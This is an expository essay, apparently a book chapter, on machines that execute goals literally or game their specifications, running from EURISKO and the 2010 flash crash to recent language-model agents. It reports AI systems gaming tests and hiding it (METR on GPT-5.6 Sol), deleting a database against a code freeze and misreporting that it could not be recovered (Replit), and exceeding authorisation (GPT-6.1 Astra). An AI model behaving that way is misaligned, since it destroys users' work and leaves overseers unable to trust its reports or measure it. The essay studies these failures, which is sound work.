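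One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat's group was excited but could not see what H59 was doing so well. After monitoring it carefully, they found that whenever EURISKO made a new conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Lenat wanted EURISKO to favour heuristics that led to good discoveries, but the program could only use its own records of which heuristics had done so. H59 improved its record by writing its own name there without discovering anything, which makes this an early case of specification gaming. Nothing in Lenat's account suggests that H59 contained any representation of the records' purpose. EURISKO varied its rules and kept those with high ratings, so it would keep a rule that happened to write its name in the right place.

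Lenat could not solve the problem by adding another rule, because EURISKO's heuristics could change any of its code, including a new safeguard. His group finally set aside a small amount of code that the rest of the program could not modify, so they did not have to predict every way a heuristic might claim credit.

Another of EURISKO's mistakes is closer to ordinary literal execution. One general heuristic was to replace a function "wherever possible" with a faster one that could often do the same job. EURISKO derived from this the advice to use the Lisp function `EQ` instead of `EQUAL`. `EQ` tests whether two items are the same object in memory, while `EQUAL` also accepts separate copies with the same contents. `EQ` therefore gives the wrong answer when a program needs to recognise a copy. Most such replacements introduced bugs when EURISKO applied them to its own code. The heuristic left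 out the condition that the faster function must give the same answer in the case at hand.

The story of H59 comes from Lenat, who built the program, and nobody else seems to have checked the run. It is still much better evidence than his later story about the Chevrolet with measles, because in the H59 account he identifies the program, the rule and its rating, and explains what he did about it.

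### An agent that tidied the disk

Protected code stops a program from changing its own scores, but it doesn't protect the user's files. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) described a hypothetical software agent told to bring disk use below 90%. The agent succeeds by deleting irreplaceable documents that it has not copied to tape. Weld and Etzioni used the example to introduce a method for preventing such harm. Their title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being.

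Their agent used classical planning. A planner starts with a description of the world, a list of actions and their effects, and a goal, then searches for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. In an invented example, a user's files fill 9.4 of her 10 megabytes of disk space, or 94%. Deleting `paper.tex`, a 0.5-megabyte file, would reduce that to 89%. An ordinary planner can accept the deletion because the goal refers only to disk space.

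Weld and Etzioni added a constraint called dont-disturb. Let W₀ describe the world before the agent acts, and Wⱼ the world after its *j*th action. C is the condition to protect, and θ is any way of replacing the variables in C with particular things, such as a named file. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if

for every step *j* and every θ: if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

The symbol ⊨ means that the description on its left guarantees the statement on its right. In words, whatever satisfied the condition at the start must go on satisfying it after every action. To protect files that have no copy, the user would write

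dont-disturb(written.to.tape(*f*) ∨ isa(*f*, file))

This requires that each *f* be on tape or still be a file (∨ means "or"). For `paper.tex` it works out as follows.

| Moment | On tape | Still a file | Condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | no | yes | yes |
| After deleting it without a copy | no | no | no |
| After copying it to tape | yes | yes | yes |
| After copying it, then deleting it | yes | no | yes |

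Before the planner adds an action to its plan, it checks each of the action's effects against each constraint. Deleting `paper.tex` means that `paper.tex` is no longer a file, which breaks the constraint if there is no copy on tape. The planner can then respond in four ways.

| Response | What it requires | Result for `paper.tex` |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | Unavailable, because the file exists |
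| Confront | The effect occurs only in certain conditions, which the planner can prevent | Unavailable, because deletion always removes the file |
| Evade | The planner can make the effect harmless | Copy the file to tape first |
| Refuse | None of the others works | Leave out the deletion and look for another way |

If there is no tape drive, the planner might delete another file that is already on tape. If nothing else frees enough space, the agent should turn down the request, because dont-disturb takes priority over the user's goal.

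The constraint does not require the agent to fix problems that existed before it started. If the user wants her files kept private but others can already read one of them, the agent doesn't have to protect that file. A practical advantage is that such constraints can never contradict each other, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

Some conditions matter only at the end. An agent that searches old mail for a message may have to uncompress the files, and the user will not mind as long as it compresses them again. For such cases Weld and Etzioni defined restore(C). If Wₙ describes the world after the last action and G is the goal, a plan satisfies it if

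for every θ: if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

The last part (¬ means "not") makes an exception for changes that the goal requires. With restore(compressed(*f*)), the agent must compress the mail files again after the search. But if the user asked for one of them uncompressed, the agent leaves it that way. The planner first finds a safe way to achieve the goal, then adds steps to clean up, and gives up on any cleanup it cannot do.

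### What the user still had to say

The method deals with much of the problem of unstated conditions, because one line protects every file against every plan. It also takes little computation to apply. Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a numerical measure of how good each outcome would be, but the agent might then have had to examine every plan to find the best one. With constraints, it could stop at the first acceptable plan.

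But the user still has to think of files as something to protect and describe the protection in terms the planner can use. Even the paper's example leaves gaps. An action that emptied `paper.tex` without deleting it would free the space and leave a file of that name, so the condition would still hold. If she had copied the paper to tape in March and rewritten it since, the agent could delete the only current version, unless someone had defined "written to tape" to mean the latest version. She could fix either gap in a few words, but to notice it she would again have to predict what a planner might do.

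A strict order of priority also leaves the agent no room for judgment. If neither is on tape, a scratch file she has forgotten gets the same protection as her thesis, and the agent will refuse an urgent request rather than delete either. Weld and Etzioni saw this problem with resources that an agent legitimately uses up. They wrote that you have to break eggs to make an omelette, but the question is how many. They suggested a further constraint to keep consumption low, but enforcing it might again require the agent to compare every plan.

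The planner also needed complete and correct information and assumed that nothing but its own actions changed the world. Neither condition would hold for long on a shared computer. Weld and Etzioni did not claim to have found the right way to represent harm, and they named relaxing these assumptions as the most important open question. They also considered an agent that would stop users from harming themselves, but guessed that people would find it extremely annoying, as the staff at Illinois had found when they proposed a question before large deletions.

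### The sell program of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. The Dow Jones index fell by 998.5 points, according to Pengelly's *Preventing a repeat of the flash crash*. That September, the staffs of the SEC and the CFTC, which regulate American securities and futures markets, published a joint report on the crash. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010, revised 2014) quotes the report's account at length.

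At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to reduce the risk on shares it already held. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The report did not name the company, but the Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that officials had confirmed it was Waddell & Reed. The company had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

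The program had far less freedom than Weld and Etzioni's agent. It had a total to sell and a target rate, and only had to calculate how much to sell next. Even so, nobody had chosen how fast it actually sold, because that depended on how much everyone else traded.

A percentage of volume is a reasonable guide when high volume means that many people want to buy. The trouble is that volume also counts contracts that traders pass quickly among themselves, and it includes the program's own sales. Suppose the market normally trades 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells leads other traders to make nine more trades. (These figures are invented.)

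| Minute | Contracts the program sells | Total volume |
|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | 0 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 900 | 19,000 |
| 2 | 1,710 | 27,100 |
| 3 | 2,439 | 34,390 |
| 4 | 3,095 | 40,951 |
| 5 | 3,686 | 46,856 |

By the fifth minute the program is selling 3,686 contracts a minute, about four times its first-minute rate of 900, although no new buyers have arrived. Selling all 75,000 contracts would take 83 minutes at the first rate but only about 20 at the second. In this example the rate would eventually level off at 9,000 a minute. If each contract led to more than about 11 trades in total, the rate would never level off. The calculation doesn't include the price, so a falling price would not slow the program down.

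The real market was more complicated, but Kirilenko and colleagues found that trading volume per minute did rise during the crash, to nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in its first 13 minutes, while the price of the E-Mini fell by 5.1%. By 2:45:28, waiting offers to buy totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

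Like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, the company had asked for output without specifying that there had to be buyers for it. A human trader who saw the price falling and the buyers leaving could have stopped to ask whether to go on. The company could also have given the program a minimum price, but the program might then have left many contracts unsold and the company's shares exposed to the fall it feared.

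### How much of the crash did it cause?

People drew very different conclusions from the same report. Daly wrote in *The Telltale Trade*, an article for a financial technology magazine, that the regulators had traced the day's events to one company's trade and its unsophisticated program. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, said in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". He said that bad economic news from Europe had unsettled the markets all day, and that sellers were already struggling to find buyers when the program started.

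Kirilenko and colleagues studied the role of high-frequency traders, companies whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. They used records of every E-Mini trade over four days, including which account made it and which side started it. They concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. When the price was about to fall, these traders sold to the last buyers at the current price before slower sellers could, which pushed the price down sooner. They did this in normal markets too, but it had a larger effect when one large seller was pushing the price in the same direction.

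The study and the official report do not independently confirm each other. The report's account of the trigger was based partly on an early version of the study, and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. Pengelly noted that not everyone in the markets accepted the official findings.

The way the fall ended suggests that the program was not the only cause. At 2:45:28 the exchange's automatic safeguard stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds, and prices steadied when it resumed, although the program still had more than half of its contracts to sell. If a five-second pause was enough to bring back buyers, their absence probably mattered at least as much as the size of the order. The program seems to have set off the fall in a market that was already fragile, and its formula had no rule for slowing down as conditions got worse. Some individual shares went on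 falling after the E-Mini had begun to recover, partly because many small investors had left standing orders to sell if the price fell below a certain level, and these orders also ran as written, whatever the reason for the fall.

### Programs that learned to score

Unlike the sell program, which followed a formula somebody had written, a reinforcement learning program develops its own strategy by trying out actions and gradually favouring those that bring a higher score. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained one to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a program with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and drove in circles hitting them while its boat crashed and caught fire. It scored higher than human players on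 average without finishing the course. Like H59, it kept whatever raised its score, and the score did not measure progress through the race.

Such behaviour can greatly disturb a measurement, as a more recent case shows. In June 2026, METR, which tests advanced AI systems, published its evaluation of OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

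METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In some cases, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it had to pass. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had previously tested with the same setup, and the estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

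| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

An invented example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, solving three, failing three and cheating on four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%, so its time horizon must be shorter than these tasks. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon must be longer. If the tester leaves out the four cheating attempts, the rate is exactly 50%, but it is based on only six attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving out the cheating removed all the data on several of the long tasks that mattered most, which helps explain why the upper limit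 was more than five years of full-time work.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other test results and the general trend that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond its competitors'. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post before publication, but METR said the review had not changed its conclusions.

### Is knowing cheating literal?

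Some of what METR counted as cheating is not literal execution. A model that uses a strategy the task disallows violates both the wording of the instruction and its purpose.

The cases are harder when the model exploits a bug that the instructions never mentioned. H59 and the boat program also did things that nobody had forbidden, but neither represented what its builders wanted. The girl who went on playing with her tablet on the table knew what her father wanted. If GPT-5.6 Sol represents the tester's purpose and acts against it, it resembles the girl, and calling it literal would be a mistake. It would still be gaming the specification, since that term describes the result and not the reasoning behind it.

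Some evidence suggests that the model did represent what the tester wanted. METR observed it reasoning about the test environment, and listed concealing misbehaviour among its undesirable tendencies. OpenAI reported incidents to METR, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence. The Decoder reported that the model exploited the tests and then tried to hide it. People usually hide what they have done only if they expect somebody to object, so the concealment is hard to explain as simple ignorance of what the tester wanted.

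It is not conclusive, though, because training might reward a model for behaviour that nobody detects, and so produce concealment without anything like a person's understanding of why others would object. METR also thought that the wording of tasks and prompts could affect how often a model cheats. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same task with different wordings. If a clearer instruction stops the cheating, the model may have been uncertain about what the task allowed, but uncertainty is a poor explanation if the model keeps cheating after the instruction rules out that exact method.

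The remedy depends on why a program acts against a user's wishes. More information about what the user wants would help an agent that deletes her thesis because it has no record of the thesis's value, but not a system that already has this information and acts against it. Monitoring and protected code like Lenat's can be used in both cases, though GPT-5.6 Sol did reach source code that the testers had tried to hide.

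METR found it somewhat reassuring that the bad behaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested OpenAI would also detect something worse. It said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. Lenat's group had investigated H59 because its Worth was almost the maximum. A heuristic that had claimed credit less often might have stayed in EURISKO much longer.

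## Language models and inferred intent, 2020 to 2026

GPT-5.6 Sol could cheat on METR's tasks only because it treated a piece of text as a task. The first large language models did this unreliably. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that came mostly from the internet.

For example, if someone types "Explain to a six-year-old why the sea is salty", a model trained only on prediction produces whatever is likely to follow that line on a web page. This might be an explanation, or it might be "Explain to a six-year-old why the sky is blue", because such lines often appear together in lists of exercises. Either continuation is good by the standard of the model's training. The model is continuing a document that contains an instruction, not carrying the instruction out, so adding another exercise is not literal execution.

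### Training on demonstrations and preferences

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that usually answered the user's request. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to provide the feedback.

The contractors first wrote the responses they thought a model should give to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those responses. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs from best to worst for about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model, a second program that scores each output to predict which one a contractor would prefer. In the usual form of such a model, the difference between two outputs' scores determines the odds of each being preferred. If an explanation of the salty sea scores 3 and the list of exercises scores 1, the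 predicted chance that a person prefers the explanation is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts to adjust the language model towards responses with higher scores.

Most of the prompts came from customers who had been trying out earlier versions, so the contractors usually had to guess what someone else wanted. The model therefore learned what the contractors thought customers wanted, which could differ from what the customers actually wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had fitted the model to the preferences of a particular group, though contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred its outputs about as often as those who had.

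The contractors preferred InstructGPT's output to GPT-3's 85% of the time, plus or minus 3 points. They preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to help it follow instructions. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. This is good evidence that GPT-3's failure to answer came mainly from what OpenAI had trained it to do, since a much smaller model did better after different training. The results are weaker evidence that InstructGPT gave customers what they wanted, because contractors judged the output rather than customers.

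InstructGPT still failed to detect false premises in instructions, which Kaplan had built CO-OP to catch in database questions. The reward model's score was itself a stated goal, so a response that only looked helpful could earn a high score, which would be specification gaming.

### Literalness as a developer's choice

Training can also make a model infer less from its instructions. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, the company trained its April 2025 model to follow instructions "more closely and more literally than its predecessors", which had inferred intent more freely. Anthropic moved in the same direction. Its 2025 guidance for the Claude 4 models told customers who liked the "above and beyond" behaviour of earlier versions that they might now have to ask for it. Huryn (2026), in *The Ultimate Guide to Claude Opus 4.7*, described the next year's change as "4.6 guessed. 4.7 stopped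 guessing", and reported that the newer model did worse on vague prompts.

According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, if a user asks for a certain format in one section of a document, the model does not extend it to the others, so she has to write that it applies to every section. In return she gets more predictable results, which matters most to companies that run the same carefully written prompt thousands of times. OpenAI told its customers that one clear sentence was almost always enough to correct GPT-4.1, but a user has to notice the problem first. OpenAI's *Prompt Migration Guide* gives "Do not include irrelevant information" as an example of an unclear instruction. Someone who writes this presumably has a good idea of what is relevant but hasn't stated it.

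In code review, the same change can bring both a gain and a loss. Many companies had told earlier models to report only serious bugs. Anthropic warned that Opus 4.8, given the same instruction, might investigate the code just as thoroughly, find the minor bugs and then leave them out. The figures below are invented and assume a program with 20 bugs, five of them serious.

| | Earlier model | More literal model |
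|---|---|---|
| Real bugs found | 12 | 16 |
| Real bugs reported | 10 | 5 |
| False alarms reported | 5 | 1 |
| Share of reports that are real bugs | 67% | 83% |
| Share of all 20 bugs reported | 50% | 25% |

The more literal model finds more bugs but reports half as many. This is an improvement if the company meant its instruction to report "only serious bugs". But the company may have written that because the earlier model reported too many trivial bugs, and then come to rely on the model not following it strictly. In that case, it loses five reports that it wanted.

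Opus 4.8 is less literal than a Unix shell, because it still has to decide what counts as serious and can use a reason if somebody supplies one. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends replacing the bare instruction "NEVER use ellipses" with an explanation that a speech program will read the text aloud and cannot pronounce them. Anthropic says the model can generalise from the explanation, so it might also avoid other symbols that the program cannot pronounce. MYCIN could not generalise in this way from the reason for its tetracycline rule.

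Developers building on these models can also choose how much a model should infer. The same Anthropic guide includes a sample prompt for making the model work out the most useful likely action and carry it out, and another for making it change nothing until the user clearly asks. A user who types "can you suggest some changes" might get edited files from one product and a list of ideas from another that runs the same model.

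OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* offers a compromise. Its sample prompts tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, but to stop before irreversible or destructive actions. Unlike DWIM's rule for when to ask, this one depends on whether the user can undo a mistake, and it relies on the model to recognise a destructive action. None of this guidance reports how often a model reads a request too literally, so it is better evidence of what the companies intended than of what users experience.

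### Walk or drive?

In February 2026 a Mastodon user named Kévin told four AI assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away. He asked whether he should walk or drive. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026), ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all recommended walking. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash, a condition Kévin left unstated, as nearly anyone would.

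A software company called Opper then asked 53 models the question, with walking and driving as the only choices. In the tester's summary, *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, 11 models correctly chose driving on a single try, but only five did so in all ten further runs. daily.dev lists the five as Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three versions of Gemini. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right. Opper also asked 10,000 people, and 71.5% of them chose driving, according to its *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Some of them may have answered carelessly, but the result is a reason not to assume that people always supply unstated conditions.

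One model, Sonar Pro, sometimes chose driving because of a calculation about calories and emissions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined this problem systematically in *The Model Says Walk*. They argued that a correct answer to the car wash question is ambiguous, because a model may have taken account of the car or may simply tend to recommend driving. To tell which, a tester can also ask about walking to the car wash to buy a gift card. That errand doesn't require the car, so a model that had taken account of the car should now recommend walking.

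They built 100 such pairs. In one, a couch that is too heavy to carry becomes a lamp. Human raters had to agree that the change reversed the right answer before the researchers included a pair. Each model answered every version seven times, and its selectivity was

selectivity = *p*A − *p*R

where *p*A is how often it chose the more demanding action, such as driving, when the condition applied, and *p*R is how often it chose that action when the condition did not. A model that always recommends driving gets 1 − 1 = 0. These are five of the eleven results.

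| | Condition applies (*p*A) | Condition removed (*p*R) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition that applied, but in 18% of its answers it acted on one that was absent. All ten models acted on absent conditions more often than they missed ones that applied. They still did worst when something had to be present at the destination. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average. The human figures overstate how well people did, because the same ratings were used to choose the pairs in the test.

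Li and colleagues also measured how strongly seven openly available models preferred walking at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The preference fell with distance in much the same way as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. The need for the car only shifted the preference towards driving by a roughly constant amount, whereas models that treated that need as decisive would have preferred driving at every distance. Six of the seven recommended walking at short range and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh recommended driving throughout, but it only weakly preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

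Unlike MYCIN, which had no knowledge of death, the language models evidently have the information that a car wash requires a car, but it is one of several influences on the answer. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence of this in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*. They wrote 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded the impossible part with numbers that made the request look like a calculation problem. When a model went along with a request, they asked it about the fact that made the request impossible, this time without the surrounding task, and it often answered correctly.

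Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models in this test, identifying the problem and declining to go ahead in 54.8% of cases. Eight of the models did so in fewer than 30%. Wu and colleagues deliberately kept requests that a strong model had got wrong, so these scores don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. More surprisingly, some responses mentioned the problem and then completed the task anyway. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, did this in 44% of cases and declined in 27%.

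DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity in the paired test but avoided only 14.4% of the impossible requests. The format may partly explain this. A question with two options already includes the right one, but a model that receives an impossible request has to raise the objection itself, as it would with most real instructions.

Better prompts have not reliably solved the problem. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly in all 100 trials when given only a short prompt that structured its reasoning. When the same text was placed inside two longer prompts of the kind commercial products use, the model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other. Li and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved selectivity, and only slightly.

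Evidence on more recent models is thin. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, Claude Opus 4.8 chose driving and gave the right reason, but it answered only once. In Opper's larger poll of 35 models, *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 chose walking and 12 chose driving. Neither poll is dated. The two research papers did not report results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The original car wash question is now so well known that a model could answer it correctly because it was trained on discussions of it, so a model that passes should also be tested on the tyre and gift card questions.

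### Agents that deleted data

A person who follows a wrong answer about a car wash wastes a short walk. The same kinds of model now also run commands on users' computers as coding agents, where mistakes can be more serious.

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from the company Replit. Tom's Hardware reported that by the eighth day he was complaining of unauthorised changes and invented data. On the ninth he discovered that the agent had deleted his live database. He had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reported that the deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything.

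The agent disregarded an explicit instruction. A program that followed the freeze literally would have left the database intact. A wrong guess about Lemkin's wishes is also a poor explanation, because he had stated them. It is less clear why the agent deleted the database. SFist (2025) described screenshots in which the agent's output included a claim that it had "panicked", but a language model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour whether or not the account is true. The public evidence comes mostly from Lemkin's posts, so it is a participant's report with some documents attached, not an investigation.

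The freeze was also only a sentence in a conversation. On a Unix system, an administrator can freeze files by removing the permission to change them, and the system then rejects any command to delete them. Replit's agent evidently still had permission to delete the database, so the freeze depended entirely on how the model responded to the instruction.

In the same month, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, reported another loss. He had asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. By his account, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked. In Windows, moving a file to a folder that does not exist can rename the file instead. Each file therefore took the same name and overwrote the one before. The agent had correctly inferred what Gupta wanted, but it did not check that the folder existed. The command interpreter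 executed each move command literally, as its predecessors had done since the 1960s.

In neither case did the agent literally execute the user's request. Literal execution would be, for example, an agent emptying a folder as instructed without noticing that the folder held the only copy of the user's thesis. Such losses may well be common, but two accounts are too few to show how common. People are probably more willing to publicise an agent that broke a clear rule than one that followed their own careless instruction.

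### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (quoted in Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model also did not always report its actions accurately. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it sometimes continued without asking the user's permission and used external tools when this was unsafe.

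Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that the same model had become less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within permitted limits.

One reason may be that an agent that persists longer has more chances to exceed its authority. If the chance is 1% at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance that it oversteps at least once is about 5% over five steps (1 − 0.99⁵) and about 39% over 50. In practice the later steps may be riskier, because an agent that has run out of permitted methods has only forbidden ones left. The user could require it to ask before every step, but then she would have to answer 50 questions, and the pilots at Cali and the users at Illinois showed that people may not consider confirmations carefully when they come too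 often or at a bad time.

OpenAI had recently reported success with the same problem. It had designed a test of whether a model would exceed its limits to complete a difficult or impossible task. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra, Its Most Advanced And Aligned AI Model Yet* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its limits 48% of the time without additional safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But Mint also reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

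OpenAI has not published enough about GPT-6.1 Astra to classify its behaviour as clearly as in the Replit case. Using a tool that the user had forbidden would be disregarding an instruction, while using one she had never mentioned might reflect a wrong guess that she would approve. OpenAI gave up a planned release when it shelved the model, which is good evidence that it considered the problem serious, but the public reports contain no failure rates.

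OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In its guidance for developers, OpenAI says that the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when a user's intent is unclear. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports.

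### Old failures and new ones

Failures over spelling and vocabulary have become rare. A current language model can usually interpret a misspelled request in words its developers never anticipated, without DWIM's scoring formula or MYCIN's fixed list of terms. A user can also ask an agent to remove the compiler's intermediate files without typing an asterisk. This reduces the danger of a mistyped command but does not eliminate it, because the agent may use an asterisk in its own command, where a stray space would delete just as many files.

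Language models still miss some of the conditions that people leave unstated. Miller's students wrote their directions in 1981 for a reader who would fill the gaps. In 2026, Anthropic advised users of Opus 4.8 to state the task, their intent and the relevant constraints at the start. Stating these is much less work than writing a program, but users still have to think of the constraints.

Some of the newer failures had no equivalent in earlier systems. The shell never added a condition that did not apply, as a model does when it recommends driving to buy a gift card. A command interpreter given a valid order to leave a file alone did so. MYCIN could not have output a warning that its cholera treatment was inadequate and then recommended it anyway.

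Inaccurate reports may be the most troublesome of these, because the older remedies depended on users finding out what had happened. The error message after `rm * .o` was unhelpful but true. Replit's agent told Lemkin that his database could not be recovered, and he seems to have believed it. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback covering database changes, and the company did recover the data.

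## What the history has been used to prove

Writers who worry about advanced AI often use literal-minded machines, real and imaginary, to argue that a very capable machine could do great harm without anyone intending it. Few of them set out the whole argument in one place, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Machines have carried out what people stated, even when it was not what they wanted.
2. Any stated goal leaves out conditions that the speaker takes for granted.
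3. Greater ability does not by itself make a machine care about those conditions.
4. A very capable machine with a plainly stated goal may therefore do great harm.

Here, "care" means only that a condition affects what the machine chooses. The argument also assumes that a more capable machine can find more ways to reach its goal and is harder to stop. Wiener's 1960 war-game example contained most of this argument, and later writers added the claim about capability.

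Unix shells and MYCIN fit the claim about past machines well. But Replit's agent deleted a database that its user had told it to leave alone, and the program in the Xerox PARC story did harm by not taking a command literally. The claim is true of many machines but not all, so anyone making the argument still has to show that a very capable machine would take instructions literally.

The claim about omitted conditions has better support because it concerns people. Miller's students left conditions out in 1981, and people still do. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks a friend for coffee without adding that she doesn't want a bag of raw beans or a cup snatched from a stranger.

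### The mother in the burning building

The best-known illustration of omitted conditions comes from *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. He imagined the Outcome Pump, a device that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The user can also set a different chance of a reset for each outcome. If a reset is 99% likely after heads and 1% likely after tails, a fair coin will come up tails 99 times as often as heads.

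In the story, a man in a wheelchair has a Pump, and his mother is trapped in a burning building. He sets the Pump so that a reset becomes less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air.

The invented figures below show why such a device would favour the explosion. Each outcome's final chance is proportional to its ordinary chance multiplied by its chance of no reset.

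| Outcome | Ordinary chance | Chance of no reset | Final chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stays inside | 99% | 1 in a billion | 1% |
| A firefighter carries her to the street | 1% | 1 in a million | 9% |
| An explosion throws her much further | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 90% |

The explosion is ordinarily a thousand times rarer than the rescue, but the settings weight it ten thousand times more heavily. Yudkowsky added that if the man forbids explosions, his mother may instead fall from a window and break her neck. A human rescuer would never consider either plan, so the man doesn't think to exclude them. Yudkowsky concluded that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

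This is a thought experiment, so it provides no evidence about any real machine. It also depends heavily on the Pump's power. Yudkowsky himself exempted genies that are not very powerful or intelligent, and a device that could only telephone the fire brigade would have been safe with the same wish. The omitted conditions aren't equally important either. He listed many things the man would want besides his mother's survival, including that the rescue should not traumatise her or kill the family dog. That list may be endless, but the part of it that keeps her alive could be fairly short. (Yudkowsky could answer that a stronger device would search further among whatever the man had not excluded.)

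In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named this kind of failure "perverse instantiation", in which a machine satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. For example, a machine with the goal of making people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. This is a form of specification gaming, but Bostrom was concerned with machines far more capable than people, and he allowed that such a machine might understand that its programmers had not intended this.

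Bostrom therefore needed the claim that ability alone does not make a machine care what people meant. In an earlier paper, he defended the "orthogonality thesis", which holds, with some caveats, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not how often people who try to build a helpful machine would end up with a harmful one.

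### Would a clever machine misread a simple request?

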